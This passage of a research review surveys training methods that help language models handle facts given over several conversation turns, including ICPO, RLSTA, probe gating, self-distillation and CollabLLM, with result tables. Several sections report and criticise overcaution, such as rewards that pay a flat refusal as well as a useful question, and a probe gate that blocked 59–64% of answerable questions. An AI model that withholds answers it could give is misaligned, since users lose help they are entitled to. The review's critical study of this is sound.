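ICPO also trains a model to hold off on answering when information is missing, but without training on conversations. DeepSeek-V3 removes one or two necessary facts from a math problem, the model being trained replies to the incomplete version, and DeepSeek-V3 classifies the reply. The reward is 1 if the model asked for clarification, asked another question, discussed the problem, hedged or refused, and 0 if it attempted an answer. On complete problems, the model gets the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer.

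Wang and colleagues tested the result on sharded GSM8K problems, grading only the final reply:

| | Before training | Accuracy reward only | ICPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.0 | 26.1 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.4 | 47.2 | 55.4 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 75% and at one point describes it as a gain over ordinary reinforcement learning. The figure matches only the comparison with the untrained models, where ICPO's gains are 93% and 56%. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, its gains are 26% and 17%, or 7 and 8 points. A recovery rate can't be calculated because the study gives no single-message scores for the same problems.

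ICPO achieved the extra gain without lowering scores on ordinary math. Across six sets of harder problems, the models averaged 23.0 and 38.2 after ICPO, compared with 22.9 and 37.8 after ordinary training. ICPO also beat four methods designed to keep a model's replies varied during training, the best of which scored 51.6 on the 7B model. The gain is therefore less likely to come simply from more varied replies.

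The reward is crude, though. A flat refusal earns as much as a question that identifies the missing fact.

### Single-turn anchors: recovering from an early answer

Waiting can't help when the user's first request is complete but mistaken. If Jay first says he makes 30 snowballs an hour and later corrects this to 20, the model was right to answer the first message and now has to change its answer. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore train models to recover from their earlier replies.

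The problem, called contextual inertia, is that a model keeps following its old reasoning after the facts have changed. GPT-4o compared each final reply with the one just before it and rated the two about equally similar whether the conversation ended well or badly. Among problems that the tested model could usually solve from a single message, GPT-4o also traced 70–90% of failures to earlier replies. The exact shares are uncertain because they depend on GPT-4o's judgments.

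In one conversation, a user asks for the total cost of John's physical therapy, then says that he went twice a week for six weeks, for two hours each time. The model invents an insurance policy that covers 80% of the cost. When the user gives the price, $125 an hour, the model still applies the invented policy and answers $600 instead of the correct $3,000.

The method, RLSTA, collects conversations like this one, in which the model does worse than it would with all the facts in one message. It then trains only the final reply, which avoids the problem of assigning credit to earlier turns. The reward has two parts:

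reward = correctness + anchor / 8

anchor = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Correctness is 1 or 0. Each p is the probability the original model would assign to one token of the reply if it had received the whole problem in a single message. The anchor is the geometric mean of these probabilities. For a three-token reply with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, it is about 0.71. A reply that mentions an invented insurance policy gets a low anchor, because a model reading the full problem would be unlikely to write it. Dividing the anchor by 8, the number of replies in each group, keeps a correct reply's reward above the group average whenever at least one reply in the group is wrong.

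The team trained four models on at most 600 math conversations each. Some conversations added facts one at a time, as in SHARDED, and others began with false values that later messages corrected. The table shows math accuracy in percent.

| | Added facts: untrained | Correctness only | With anchor | Corrected facts: untrained | Correctness only | With anchor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
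| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.3 | 63.6 | 71.5 | 60.3 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.8 | 80.3 | 85.7 | 66.9 | 83.6 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.2 | 83.9 | 90.3 | 81.4 | 88.2 | 89.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.0 | 60.8 | 64.9 | 58.5 | 62.0 | 64.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from rewarding correct final replies in difficult conversations. The anchor adds 4 to 8 points when the user adds facts, but makes almost no difference when the user corrects them. It may matter most when answers can't be checked automatically, since training with the anchor alone did about as well as the full method.

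The models also improved on tasks they weren't trained on. Code scores rose by 4 to 18 points. On the summary task, three of the four models recovered 30% to 45% of what they had lost relative to their single-message scores, while Qwen2.5-7B didn't improve. Single-message math scores barely changed, averaging 82.6% before training and 83.1% after, so a drop in single-message performance doesn't explain the gains.

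Chen and colleagues compared RLSTA with the published RLAAR results for Qwen2.5-7B on four tasks. Average performance over several turns rose from 55% of single-turn performance to 74% with RLSTA and 76% with RLAAR. It reached 77% when the RLSTA model's prompt also included an instruction to abstain. So a model can recover about as much of the loss by learning to revise early answers as by learning to withhold them, and combining the two added little in this test.

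### Do models already detect missing information?

If a model's internal activity already indicates when a request is incomplete, software could read that signal and make the model wait, without training the model. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) looked for the signal with probes, simple classifiers that make predictions from that activity.

The probes worked well on single messages. Those trained on one set of math problems had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97 on another set. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

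The team then built 423 conversations of three to five turns, each revealing the facts of a task one by one. In 74% to 98% of these conversations, the probes trained on single messages indicated too early, typically by one or two turns, that the model had enough information.

Probes trained on the conversations scored about 0.93, but much of that reflects position, because later turns are more likely to be complete. When the team compared only moments at the same turn number, the average was about 0.80. A classifier that saw only the words in the user's messages scored 0.79. The information is present inside the model, but there is no sign that the model contains more information about what is missing than the user's wording does. The probes also can't show whether the model uses this information. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*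 (2026) describes models that detect that information is missing but keep reasoning anyway.

Kamiński and colleagues also tested using the signal to decide when the model should ask a clarifying question. Whenever a probe classified the request as incomplete, the software prompted the model to ask one, and a simulated user answered from the facts it had not yet given. The table gives the percentage of conversations that ended successfully.

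| | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No remedy | 76.4 | 59.8 | 50.6 | 81.1 |
| Gate using the probe | 69.3 | 68.1 | 58.4 | 85.3 |
| Gate using the true labels | 72.1 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 86.1 |
| Asking until the user has no facts left | 82.0 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 91.5 |
| Recap | 83.7 | 82.5 | 63.1 | 85.6 |

The probe gate clearly helped two models and harmed one, and it didn't reliably beat a recap. Better detection would have made little difference, since even a gate that always detected correctly whether the request was complete scored at most 8 points higher. Asking until the user had nothing left to add worked better but, like the recap, it required knowing when the user would finish.

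Answering too early also did surprisingly little harm. With the probe gate in place, conversations that contained a premature answer ended correctly about as often as the others, within 4 points for every model. In one, the user asks how much a muffin sale will raise, and the model answers $144, then corrects this to $108 after learning that a quarter of the muffins are for charity. These conversations are short, and early answers may do more harm in longer ones. Still, the result fits with RLSTA's success, since what matters is whether the model revises its answer when it gets new facts.

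### When waiting has a cost

The main objection to these results is that the tests don't penalize waiting. The simulated user supplies every fact whether or not the model asks, so a model could reply "Abstain" four times, then answer correctly and get full marks. A real user might want a rough draft to react to, might not realize a detail matters, or might leave after the second refusal. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user volunteers everything and that their method doesn't teach a model to ask for missing details.

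Kamiński and colleagues found that the probe gate lowered success rates when the user ignored the model's questions and just read out the next fact. Qwen's rate fell from 75.9% to 59.6% and Granite's from 58.9% to 49.2%. Even when the user did answer, most gated conversations contained at least one question that the remaining facts couldn't answer.

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to ask about details missing from image requests and rewarded it for the share of details it recovered. They trained one version with a simulated user who answered every question, and another with a simulated user who could lose patience and stop at any point.

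When the user was patient, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the details and the two trained versions recovered 78.2% and 76.4%. When the user was impatient and stopped early, the version trained with patient users recovered 69.1% and the version trained with impatient users recovered 65.9%. Good questions therefore still helped with impatient users, but training with such users gave no advantage.

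Questions also take effort to answer. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), people compared conversations with different numbers of questions. They judged the questions more burdensome in the conversation with more of them 91% of the time, but judged that conversation more tiring overall only 63% of the time. The benchmark in *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) accounts for the effort of interaction, based mainly on how much text the model writes. The paper also reports how often a model keeps asking until the test forces it to answer.

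Training may also teach models to withhold answers they could give. RLAAR's results suggest that this did not happen at its default setting, because a model that refused complete requests would have scored lower on CONCAT. The collapse at an abstention ratio of 0.5 shows how easily the training can go wrong. Kamiński's probe gate also withheld too many answers on single messages, blocking 64% of Qwen's answers to answerable questions and 59% of Granite's.

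Tong and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they varied the share of incomplete problems in Qwen3-8B's training data:

| Share of incomplete problems | Score on incomplete problems | GSM8K accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 28.3 | 92.5% |
| 30% | 43.8 | 90.1% |
| 50% | 53.2 | 82.1% |

After more training, with 30% of the problems incomplete, the model scored 59.0 on LiveBench, a broad set of ordinary tasks, the same as a model trained only on complete problems. It lost about 2 points on GSM8K and on a set of science problems.

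Their reward also partly helps users who don't want to wait. A question about the missing fact scores 1, an answer in terms of the unknown scores 0.6, and a plain refusal scores 0.3. In Jay's case, if the user mentions that some snowballs melt but not how many, the model could reply that Jay needs 60 / (20 − x) hours, where x is the number that melt each hour. This gives the user a usable formula and shows which number is missing.

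The same reward gives −0.3 to a definite answer based on a stated assumption and −1 to an answer that hides its assumption. These penalties make sense for math, where a wrong number is useless. But a user who asks for an email or a slogan may want a draft with its assumptions stated, and a model trained this way would learn to avoid writing one.

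## Training experiments that teach a model its own single-turn behaviour

Llama 3.1 8B solves 71.5% of the split math problems from Laban's benchmark when all the shards arrive in one message, but only 44.7% when they arrive one per turn. Because the model already has the skill, it can be trained to use it in conversation without a reward or a stronger model. One copy of the model gets the merged prompt, another gets the conversation, and training adjusts the second copy to answer like the first.

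Researchers call this self-distillation. In ordinary distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher, usually a larger model. A larger model may be a poor teacher here because every model that Laban and colleagues tested also got lost over several turns. In self-distillation, the same model is both student and teacher, and the teacher does better only because it works under easier conditions. It often gets extra information, such as a worked solution. For split problems, it gets the same facts in a better arrangement. The conversation can also be shorter for the teacher. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) uses a teacher that restarts from a summary after each short segment, while the student follows the whole session.

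### Fixed transcripts and the model's own replies

The simplest way to teach a model how to behave in a conversation is supervised fine-tuning, which makes each token of an example reply more likely. The examples are fixed transcripts, but in use a model continues from its own earlier replies. If the assistant in every training transcript waits for all five of Jay's facts before answering, the model gets no practice at replying after it has already said "3 hours".

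Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, explain how such errors compound. When a student model deviates slightly from the teacher's examples, it reaches a situation they don't cover, where it is more likely to deviate again. If its error rate on those examples is ε, the total error over T steps grows, in the worst case, in proportion to εT², so doubling the number of steps quadruples it.

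On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch by training on text the student has written. At each position, the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token. That is far more information than GRPO's single reward for a whole conversation, and it is available even when the student fails every attempt. But the method depends on the teacher giving good guidance after the student makes mistakes, and Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher may not do this.

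### Learning to wait, then learning to answer

*Found in Conversation* combines both kinds of training. Its math training problems come from GSM8K but exclude the 103 used in the test. GPT-4o split each training problem into three to eight shards, and the researchers filtered the results much as Laban's team had.

Training starts with supervised examples in which the assistant puts off answering until the last shard. GPT-4o-mini wrote these holding replies, about 45% of them as questions and 55% as statements, and varied the wording so that the model wouldn't memorize a phrase. Early replies are general, while later ones may ask for a specific fact, but only if a judge confirms that the user hasn't revealed it yet. The final reply is one of the model's own correct answers to the CONCAT prompt, or GSM8K's reference solution for the few problems that a model never solved.

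Fine-tuning on these examples leaves the model too ready to wait, so the researchers follow it with self-distillation. With Jay's problem, one training step would work like this:

1. The student receives Jay's messages one at a time and writes its own replies to the first four. Suppose the fourth reply is "3 hours".
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, receives the five facts as a bullet list. It writes an answer that begins "Jay needs 60 / 12 = 5 hours".
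3. The software places the teacher's answer after the bullet list and also after the student's conversation. At each token of the answer, it records both models' probabilities for the next token.
4. The software measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ and adjusts the student to reduce the difference.

The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over the tokens of the answer:

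JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p log(p / m) + ½ Σ q log(q / m), with m = (p + q) / 2

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sums run over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that after "Jay needs 60 /", the teacher gives "12" a probability of 0.9 and "20" a probability of 0.1. The student, with "3 hours" in its input, gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The averages m are 0.6 and 0.4, and the divergence is about 0.21 (using natural logarithms). It would be 0 if the two models gave identical probabilities and 0.69 if no token had a nonzero probability under both. If training moves the student's probabilities to 0.85 and 0.15, the divergence at this token falls to 0.003.

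At this stage, the student learns to give the right answer even though the wrong "3 hours" reply is in its input, but training does not correct that reply. This method avoids the problem with GRPO, which also reinforces the wrong answers in a successful conversation.

### How much of the math loss the training recovers

The test used Laban's 103 split GSM8K problems, with ten runs of each. CONCAT and FULL scores from before training serve as the ceilings.

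| | CONCAT, before | CONCAT, after | SHARDED, before | SHARDED, after | Recovery, CONCAT as ceiling | Recovery, FULL as ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 52.6 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 100% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 72.3 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 82.6 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 76% | 78% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 77.8 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 82% | 80% |
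| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 88.0 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 75% | 78% |

The rules and judges that the same researchers tried on untrained models never recovered more than a quarter of the lost performance. The gains from training are too large to be chance, because the 95% confidence interval for each model's improvement lies above 13 points. The claim of complete recovery is less certain, since the interval for Llama 3.1 8B's trained SHARDED score runs from 65.4 to 77.8.

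Some of the improvement comes from the models attempting an answer more often. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B ended 22.2% of conversations without attempting an answer after the last shard, and training cut this to 3.3%. If the trained model solves the conversations it newly answers about as often as the others, they account for roughly 14 points of its 27-point gain. For Qwen2.5 7B, which rarely failed to attempt an answer, the same estimate gives 3 points of a 20-point gain, so most of its gain must come from better answers.

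Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, lost 7.6 points on CONCAT and 4.2 on FULL, so its 100% recovery partly reflects a trade of single-turn skill for multi-turn skill. The larger four lost at most 4.4 points on either measure. However, grade-school math is a narrow test of what the training may have damaged. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that training a model to express much less uncertainty can substantially harm its reasoning, even when all the training answers are correct. The teachers in that experiment had the solution, which gives them more reason to sound certain than a teacher with only a complete question. But none of the five models above is a reasoning model, so their results don't rule out this risk for models that check and correct themselves at length before answering.

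Token use also fell by 17% to 33% for four of the models and stayed level for Llama 3.2 3B. The number of turns hardly changed, so the reduction came from the models asking brief questions instead of writing long solutions based on guesses.

### What each part of the training contributes

The researchers tested the stages separately on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training | SHARDED accuracy | Recovery, CONCAT as ceiling |
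| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44.7 | 0% |
| Supervised examples only | 55.6 | 41% |
| Supervised examples, then distillation with holding replies from a fixed collection | 60.0 | 57% |
| Supervised examples, then distillation with the student's own replies | 71.7 | 100% |

Learning to wait therefore recovers less than half the loss. The largest single gain, 11.7 points, comes from replacing fixed replies with the student's own in the distillation stage. We would expect this if the model needs practice at answering after its own mistakes. The table has no row for distillation without the supervised stage, so it doesn't show whether a model has to learn to wait first.

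Ordinary distillation from Llama 3.1 8B lowered the SHARDED score of the smaller Llama 3.2 3B from 39.2 to 30.7. Training on holding replies written by GPT-4o-mini doesn't seem to have passed on that model's skill either. Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.1 when trained on holding replies it had written itself, against 71.7 with GPT-4o-mini's. Llama's own replies were less likely to ask for the specific missing fact, which would matter to a real user but doesn't affect the score.

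In all of these tests, the simulated user never makes a mistake. The researchers also tested conversations in which the user gives a false value and corrects it later, for example by pricing a pair of shoes at $250 and then saying they cost $320. Trained Llama 3.1 8B solved 69.5% of these conversations and 71.0% of the ordinary ones on the same 20 problems, so the training doesn't depend on every early message being true. This doesn't show whether training made the model better at handling corrections, because the researchers didn't run the untrained model on these conversations.

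The training and test problems also come from the same source, and the same procedure split them into messages. In both sets, the question comes first and each later message adds about one fact. A model could learn this pattern along with the more general skill of combining facts, and a test on 103 problems of the same type can't separate the two.

### Transfer to databases and software tools

The researchers also tested whether the skill learned on math carries over to writing database queries and calling software tools. They briefly fine-tuned each math-trained model further, with 96 to 201 examples for database queries and 45 to 67 for tool calls. Only the last reply in each example contributed to the training, which took at most six hours on one A100 graphics processor.

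| | Database, before | Database, after | Recovery, FULL as ceiling | Actions, before | Actions, after | Recovery, FULL as ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.3 | 51.1 | 88% | 37.8 | 76.2 | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.4 | 62.0 | 83% | 45.0 | 84.9 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.7 | 70.9 | 75% | 42.4 | 85.0 | 80% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 31.5 | 58.3 | 94% | 27.9 | 65.5 | 124% |
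| Phi-4 14B | 38.5 | 82.2 | 85% | 29.9 | 89.0 | 133% |

(With CONCAT as the ceiling, Llama 3.2 3B's recovery on databases would be 327%, because joining the shards cuts its single-message score from 54.5 to 33.2.)

These are large gains from few examples, but they are weak evidence of transfer. After training, Phi-4 scored 89.0 on actions over several turns, while the original model scored 74.5 with the complete instruction in one message, so recovering its single-turn behaviour can't explain the whole gain. The benchmark accepts tool calls only in a strict format. Phi-4 and OLMo often broke that format before training, and the new examples taught them to follow it.

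The examples may have taught more than the format, since each one also shows a correct answer at the end of a conversation about the new task. To measure transfer, the researchers would need to give the same examples to models without the math training. RLAAR is cleaner evidence that this kind of skill can carry over, because it trained on no database queries. But it barely helped on actions, which adds to the suspicion that much of the math-trained models' gain on actions came from the new examples.

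### MAIGO: a teacher without the model's old replies

*Found in Conversation* applies distillation only to the last reply. *MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also applies it to earlier replies, because each becomes part of the next turn's input.

Finding a suitable teacher for the middle of a conversation is difficult. A teacher given the whole snowball problem would favor "5 hours" before the user has mentioned melting, and one given the student's earlier replies would inherit the errors in them. For these turns, MAIGO gives its teacher only the user's messages so far.

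Suppose the student guesses after the third message that Jay wants 40 snowballs and answers "2 hours". The user then says Jay wants 60. If the student repeats "2 hours", a teacher that has only the user's four messages will give that reply a low probability, and training will discourage it. But the teacher may well give "3 hours" a high probability, because the four messages look like a complete problem. The method removes errors that the student carries over from its own replies, but it doesn't prevent premature answers.

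Not every comparison with this teacher is equally useful. When the student has drifted far from anything the teacher would write, the teacher's probabilities are a poor guide. MAIGO therefore gives each middle reply a weight:

weight = median difference / (median difference + this reply's difference)

The difference is the average gap between the two models' log-probabilities for the words in the reply, and the median covers the conversation so far. A reply with the median difference gets a weight of 0.5, and one with three times that difference gets 0.25.

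For the final answer, MAIGO's teacher receives all the user's messages followed by a complete statement of the task. The student writes the answer and the teacher supplies probabilities for the student's words, whereas in *Found in Conversation* the teacher writes the answer. MAIGO's teacher also changes during training, because it is a slowly updated average of the student's versions. About one training step in five uses complete single-message prompts to protect the model's ordinary performance.

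The team trained a separate adapter (a small set of added weights) for each task, using about 6,400 conversations per task. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B, averaged over four training runs:

| | FULL, before | FULL, after | SHARDED, before | SHARDED, after | Recovery, FULL before training as ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Math | 89.1 | 90.3 | 70.5 | 82.5 | 65% |
| Actions | 82.2 | 82.1 | 17.8 | 46.8 | 45% |
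| Database | 61.2 | 59.6 | 42.2 | 50.0 | 41% |
| Code | 84.8 | 82.5 | 80.6 | 85.2 | 110% |
| Average | 79.3 | 78.6 | 52.8 | 66.1 | 50% |

The code result means little because the untrained model lost only 4 points over several turns. Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B did better on code in conversation than with a single message even before training. On the other three tasks together, MAIGO recovered 48% of the loss for Qwen2.5 7B, 52% for Qwen2.5 3B and 62% for Llama 3.1 8B. A single adapter trained on all four tasks also raised Qwen2.5 7B's average in SHARDED, to 68.3, although it processed four times as many conversations as each separate adapter.

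In one test conversation, a user asks for the difference between Alice's and Erica's ages. Erica is 30, Beth is 5 years older than Erica, and Alice is 7 years older than Beth. The untrained model answers 5 after the message about Beth and then 7, having lost track of whose ages it should compare. The model trained with MAIGO also answers 5 too early, but it ends with the correct 12. On the actions task, too, most of the improvement appears only after the last shard. MAIGO seems to teach models to recover from premature answers more than to wait until they have all the information.

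Removing parts of the method from Qwen2.5 7B's training gave similar results. Without any training of the middle replies, the average SHARDED score was 61.6, so training the final answer provides about two-thirds of the gain. Training the middle replies at equal weight raised the score only to 62.8. Training them therefore helped much only when the less reliable comparisons were given less weight.

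Zheng and colleagues report that MAIGO clearly beat three other training methods given the same number of steps. Supervised fine-tuning scored 53.0, ordinary GRPO 55.2 and RLSTA 57.6. RLSTA's result looks low, because the method raised the same model's math score by 22 points in its own study but by only 6.5 in this one, where it was trained with a learning rate about a seventeenth of MAIGO's and for at most 100 steps. The two studies used different tests, but a longer or better-tuned run might well close some of the gap with MAIGO.

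MAIGO's gains are also no larger than those from deleting the model's old replies at run time. Deleting them improved the untrained Qwen2.5 7B's final answers by 18 points on math and 38 on actions, compared with 12 and 29 from training. The two sets of scores come from slightly different procedures. When math answers were graded in the same direct way, training gained 17 points. But training leaves the old replies available when a user refers back to them.

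### Comparing the two methods

| | *Found in Conversation* | MAIGO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher's input for the final answer | All shards in one message | The user's messages and the complete task |
| Training for earlier replies | Written examples of waiting | A teacher that gets only the user's messages |
| Training tasks | Math, with 45 to 201 further examples for each new task | About 6,400 conversations for each of four tasks |
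| Math problems in the test | 103 | 1,319 |
| Math recovery, Qwen2.5 7B (FULL as ceiling) | 78% | 65% |
| Math recovery, Llama 3.1 8B (FULL as ceiling) | 97% | 80% |

*Found in Conversation* reports recovery rates 13 to 17 percentage points higher than MAIGO's, but that difference isn't enough to show which method is better. The two studies used different simulated users and different problems, and Qwen2.5 7B scored 58.9 before training in one and 70.5 in the other. MAIGO's figures are also more precise, because they come from a larger test and repeated training runs.

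Neither paper gives the computing time for its main training, so we can only compare how much computing they need by looking at their designs. *Found in Conversation* needs an extra stage and a collection of holding replies, while MAIGO needs no written replies but trains on thousands of conversations for every task. Unlike a mediator or a reset, neither method adds calls or delay after training.

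### Users who consider a change and reject it

Users sometimes suggest a change and then decide against it. Someone might ask whether Jay could make 30 snowballs an hour, then say to ignore that. Merging all the user's messages, as *Found in Conversation* does for its teacher, would give the teacher both the original number and the rejected one. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts self-distillation to this case with a method called Intent-OPSD. It gives the teacher a single message containing the revised problem if the user accepts the change, or the original problem if the user rejects it.

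The test has 414 tasks from Laban's benchmark, each in four versions. One version only reveals the shards. In each of the other three, the user also asks two clarifying questions, proposes and accepts a change, or proposes and rejects one. Only the final response counts towards accuracy. The table shows average accuracy for four models on math, code, database and action tasks.

| | Shards only | Clarifying questions | Change accepted | Change rejected |
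| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 46.1 | 42.7 | 41.0 | 31.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.6 | 51.8 | 43.0 | 39.1 |
| Intent-OPSD | 59.4 | 55.6 | 50.9 | 38.6 |
| Recovery with Intent-OPSD, single message as ceiling | 34% | 30% | 23% | 13% |

The supervised version was trained on conversations recorded from the Intent-OPSD student, with the teacher's correct answers at the end. It gained 7.1 points on average, compared with 10.8 for Intent-OPSD. Training on correct answers that follow the model's own replies seems to provide most of the benefit. Matching the teacher's probabilities adds less, mainly when the user accepts a change.

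Rejected changes remain the hardest case. Qwen3-8B's score on math problems with a rejected change fell from 37.9% to 23.3% after training. Models often treat anything the user has mentioned as still applying. Across ten untrained models, the rejected value or instruction appeared in 60% of the final responses that went wrong only after a rejection.

Intent-OPSD recovers much less, even when the user only adds facts. On math, Llama 3.1 8B recovered 49% of its lost performance and Qwen2.5 7B recovered 32%, compared with 97% and 78% in *Found in Conversation*. The difference could be due to the lack of a separate stage that teaches waiting, the small training sets of 201 to 455 problems for each model and task, or the stricter scoring. The near-complete recovery in *Found in Conversation* is therefore better read as the result of one recipe on one kind of problem than as typical of self-distillation.

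Larger models could in principle also be trained on their own single-turn behaviour, because they still do worse when a task is split over several turns. On these tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 95% with a single message and 62% with shards, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 93% and 64%. Gemma 4 26B, the largest model trained in any of the three studies, recovered 49% of its loss in the version with shards only, so there is no sign so far that the method stops working as models grow.

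The supply of training conversations may be a harder limit. In all three studies, the teacher's complete prompt comes from a benchmark. Ordinary chat logs have no such prompt, so someone would have to work out which requirements the user still wanted by the end of each conversation. A mistake there would teach the student to answer the wrong request confidently.

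## Training with simulated users and rewards for the whole conversation

Self-distillation teaches a model to answer well once the user has supplied everything, but gives it little practice at finding out what the user has left unsaid. Other training methods try to reward useful questions. The model talks to a simulated user, and each reply is rewarded according to how the conversation turns out.

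### Why judging one reply at a time favors a guess

Developers usually tune chatbots on people's judgments of single replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A full answer judged on its own looks more helpful than a clarifying question, even if it relies on a wrong assumption, because the assumption causes problems only in later turns. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue in *COLLABLLM* that this is why chatbots tend to answer vague requests directly.

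In one of their test conversations, a user asks for a Python function that splits a text file into tokens. The untrained model writes one immediately, but its code also removes punctuation and common words, which the user never requested. The simulated user objects and the model revises the code, but the final version is still wrong. The trained model first asks which tokenizer to use and how to handle errors, then writes code that passes every test.

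The researchers used several rules to score two opening replies, one that wrote code prematurely and one that asked a question. A judge of helpfulness preferred the code. A rule that checked only for a correct solution gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no solution. Adding points for brevity and engagement put the question slightly ahead, but it won by a wide margin only when the score also covered the next two or three turns.

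### The multi-turn-aware reward

Wu and colleagues' method, CollabLLM, gives each reply the average score of the conversations that could follow it. They call this the multi-turn-aware reward:

MR(m | h, g) = average of R(h + m + f | g) over possible continuations f

Here m is the reply, h is the conversation up to the user's latest message, g is the user's goal, and R scores a whole conversation. The software can't examine every continuation, so it estimates the average from a few:

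1. The model writes a reply.
2. GPT-4o-mini plays the user, and the conversation continues for up to two more turns. The software does this three times.
3. It scores each of the three conversations.
4. The average of the three scores becomes the reward for the reply.

The simulated user is given the goal, such as a finished article or a complete math problem. Its prompt tells it to save effort by starting with vague requests, to make occasional mistakes, and to end the chat when it is satisfied. Unlike the simulated user in SHARDED, it doesn't have to reveal every fact.

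The score for a conversation has three parts:

R = task success + interactivity − min(λ × tokens, 1)

The software measures task success by extracting the final solution and comparing it with a reference. A language model judge rates interactivity from 0 to 1. The last term is a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write. The penalty per token, λ, is 0.0005 for code and math, so the penalty reaches its cap at 2,000 tokens. For documents, which are longer, λ is 0.0001.

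Suppose a user asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs at 20 an hour, without mentioning that any melt. The model could answer "3 hours" or ask whether he loses any along the way. With invented figures for three continuations of each reply, the calculation looks like this:

| Reply | What happens next | Success | Interactivity | Token charge | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "3 hours" | The user accepts it | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
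| "3 hours" | The user asks for the working, and the model explains | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| "3 hours" | The user objects that some melt, and the model corrects itself | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.15 |
| Question | The user gives the melting rate, and the model answers 5 hours | 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 1.85 |
| Question | The same, with a longer explanation | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.80 |
| Question | The user doesn't know, and the model answers 3 hours | 0 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

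The guess scores 0.23 on average and the question 1.32. Without the marks for interactivity, the question would still score higher, by 0.48 to 0.07. But the result depends on how the simulated user behaves. If the user always mentioned the melting rate eventually, as in SHARDED, both replies could lead to the right answer and the question would lose most of its advantage in task success.

### Turning the reward into training

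To build training data, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o play the assistant and write several candidate replies at each turn. They ranked the candidates by reward and added the best one to the conversation, followed by the simulated user's response. This produced 500 conversations for each task, averaging about five turns.

Supervised fine-tuning then trains a model on the winning replies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs, making the winning reply more likely relative to a losing one. The researchers also continued training each resulting model on its own replies, calculating the reward during training. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, for the supervised model and an online version of DPO for the DPO model.

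Looking ahead adds a lot of computation during training, but none afterwards. Each further turn requires a message from the simulated user and a reply from the model, so three continuations of two turns require 12 messages for every reply scored, plus the calls to the judge. Looking one turn ahead would require 6 messages, and three turns 18. In a comparison on document writing, looking further ahead generally improved both the documents and the conversations, and all three rewards limited to the present reply did worse. The researchers chose two turns as a compromise.

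### Results on documents, code and math

The tests used 100 articles from the website Medium, 600 programming problems and 200 hard competition math problems. GPT-4o-mini played the user again. The researchers compared four trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B with the untrained model, which they tested with and without a "proactive" prompt telling it to ask clarifying questions. BLEU measures how closely the final document matches the original article.

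| | Documents (BLEU) | Code passed | Math correct | Tokens: documents / code / math | Interactivity: documents / code / math |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 2,490 / 1,590 / 3,400 | 46 / 22 / 44 |
| Proactive prompt | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 2,180 / 1,510 / 2,900 | 62 / 34 / 46 |
| Supervised | 35.2 | 11.7% | 13.5% | 2,210 / 1,350 / 2,880 | 68 / 42 / 58 |
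| Supervised, then PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% | 2,000 / 1,350 / 2,590 | 78 / 41 / 52 |
| DPO | 36.4 | 12.3% | 15.5% | 2,150 / 1,350 / 2,400 | 82 / 47 / 50 |
| DPO, then online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 2,000 / 1,310 / 2,370 | 92 / 52 / 60 |

The paper reports that online DPO improved task performance by 18.5% and interactivity by 46.3%. These are relative gains averaged over the three tasks and measured against the better of the two baselines, except on math interactivity, where the paper uses the untrained model even though the proactive prompt scored higher. Online DPO beat the proactive prompt by 1.8 points on documents, 2 on code and 4 on math. The math gain is 8 problems out of 200, which could easily be partly due to chance.

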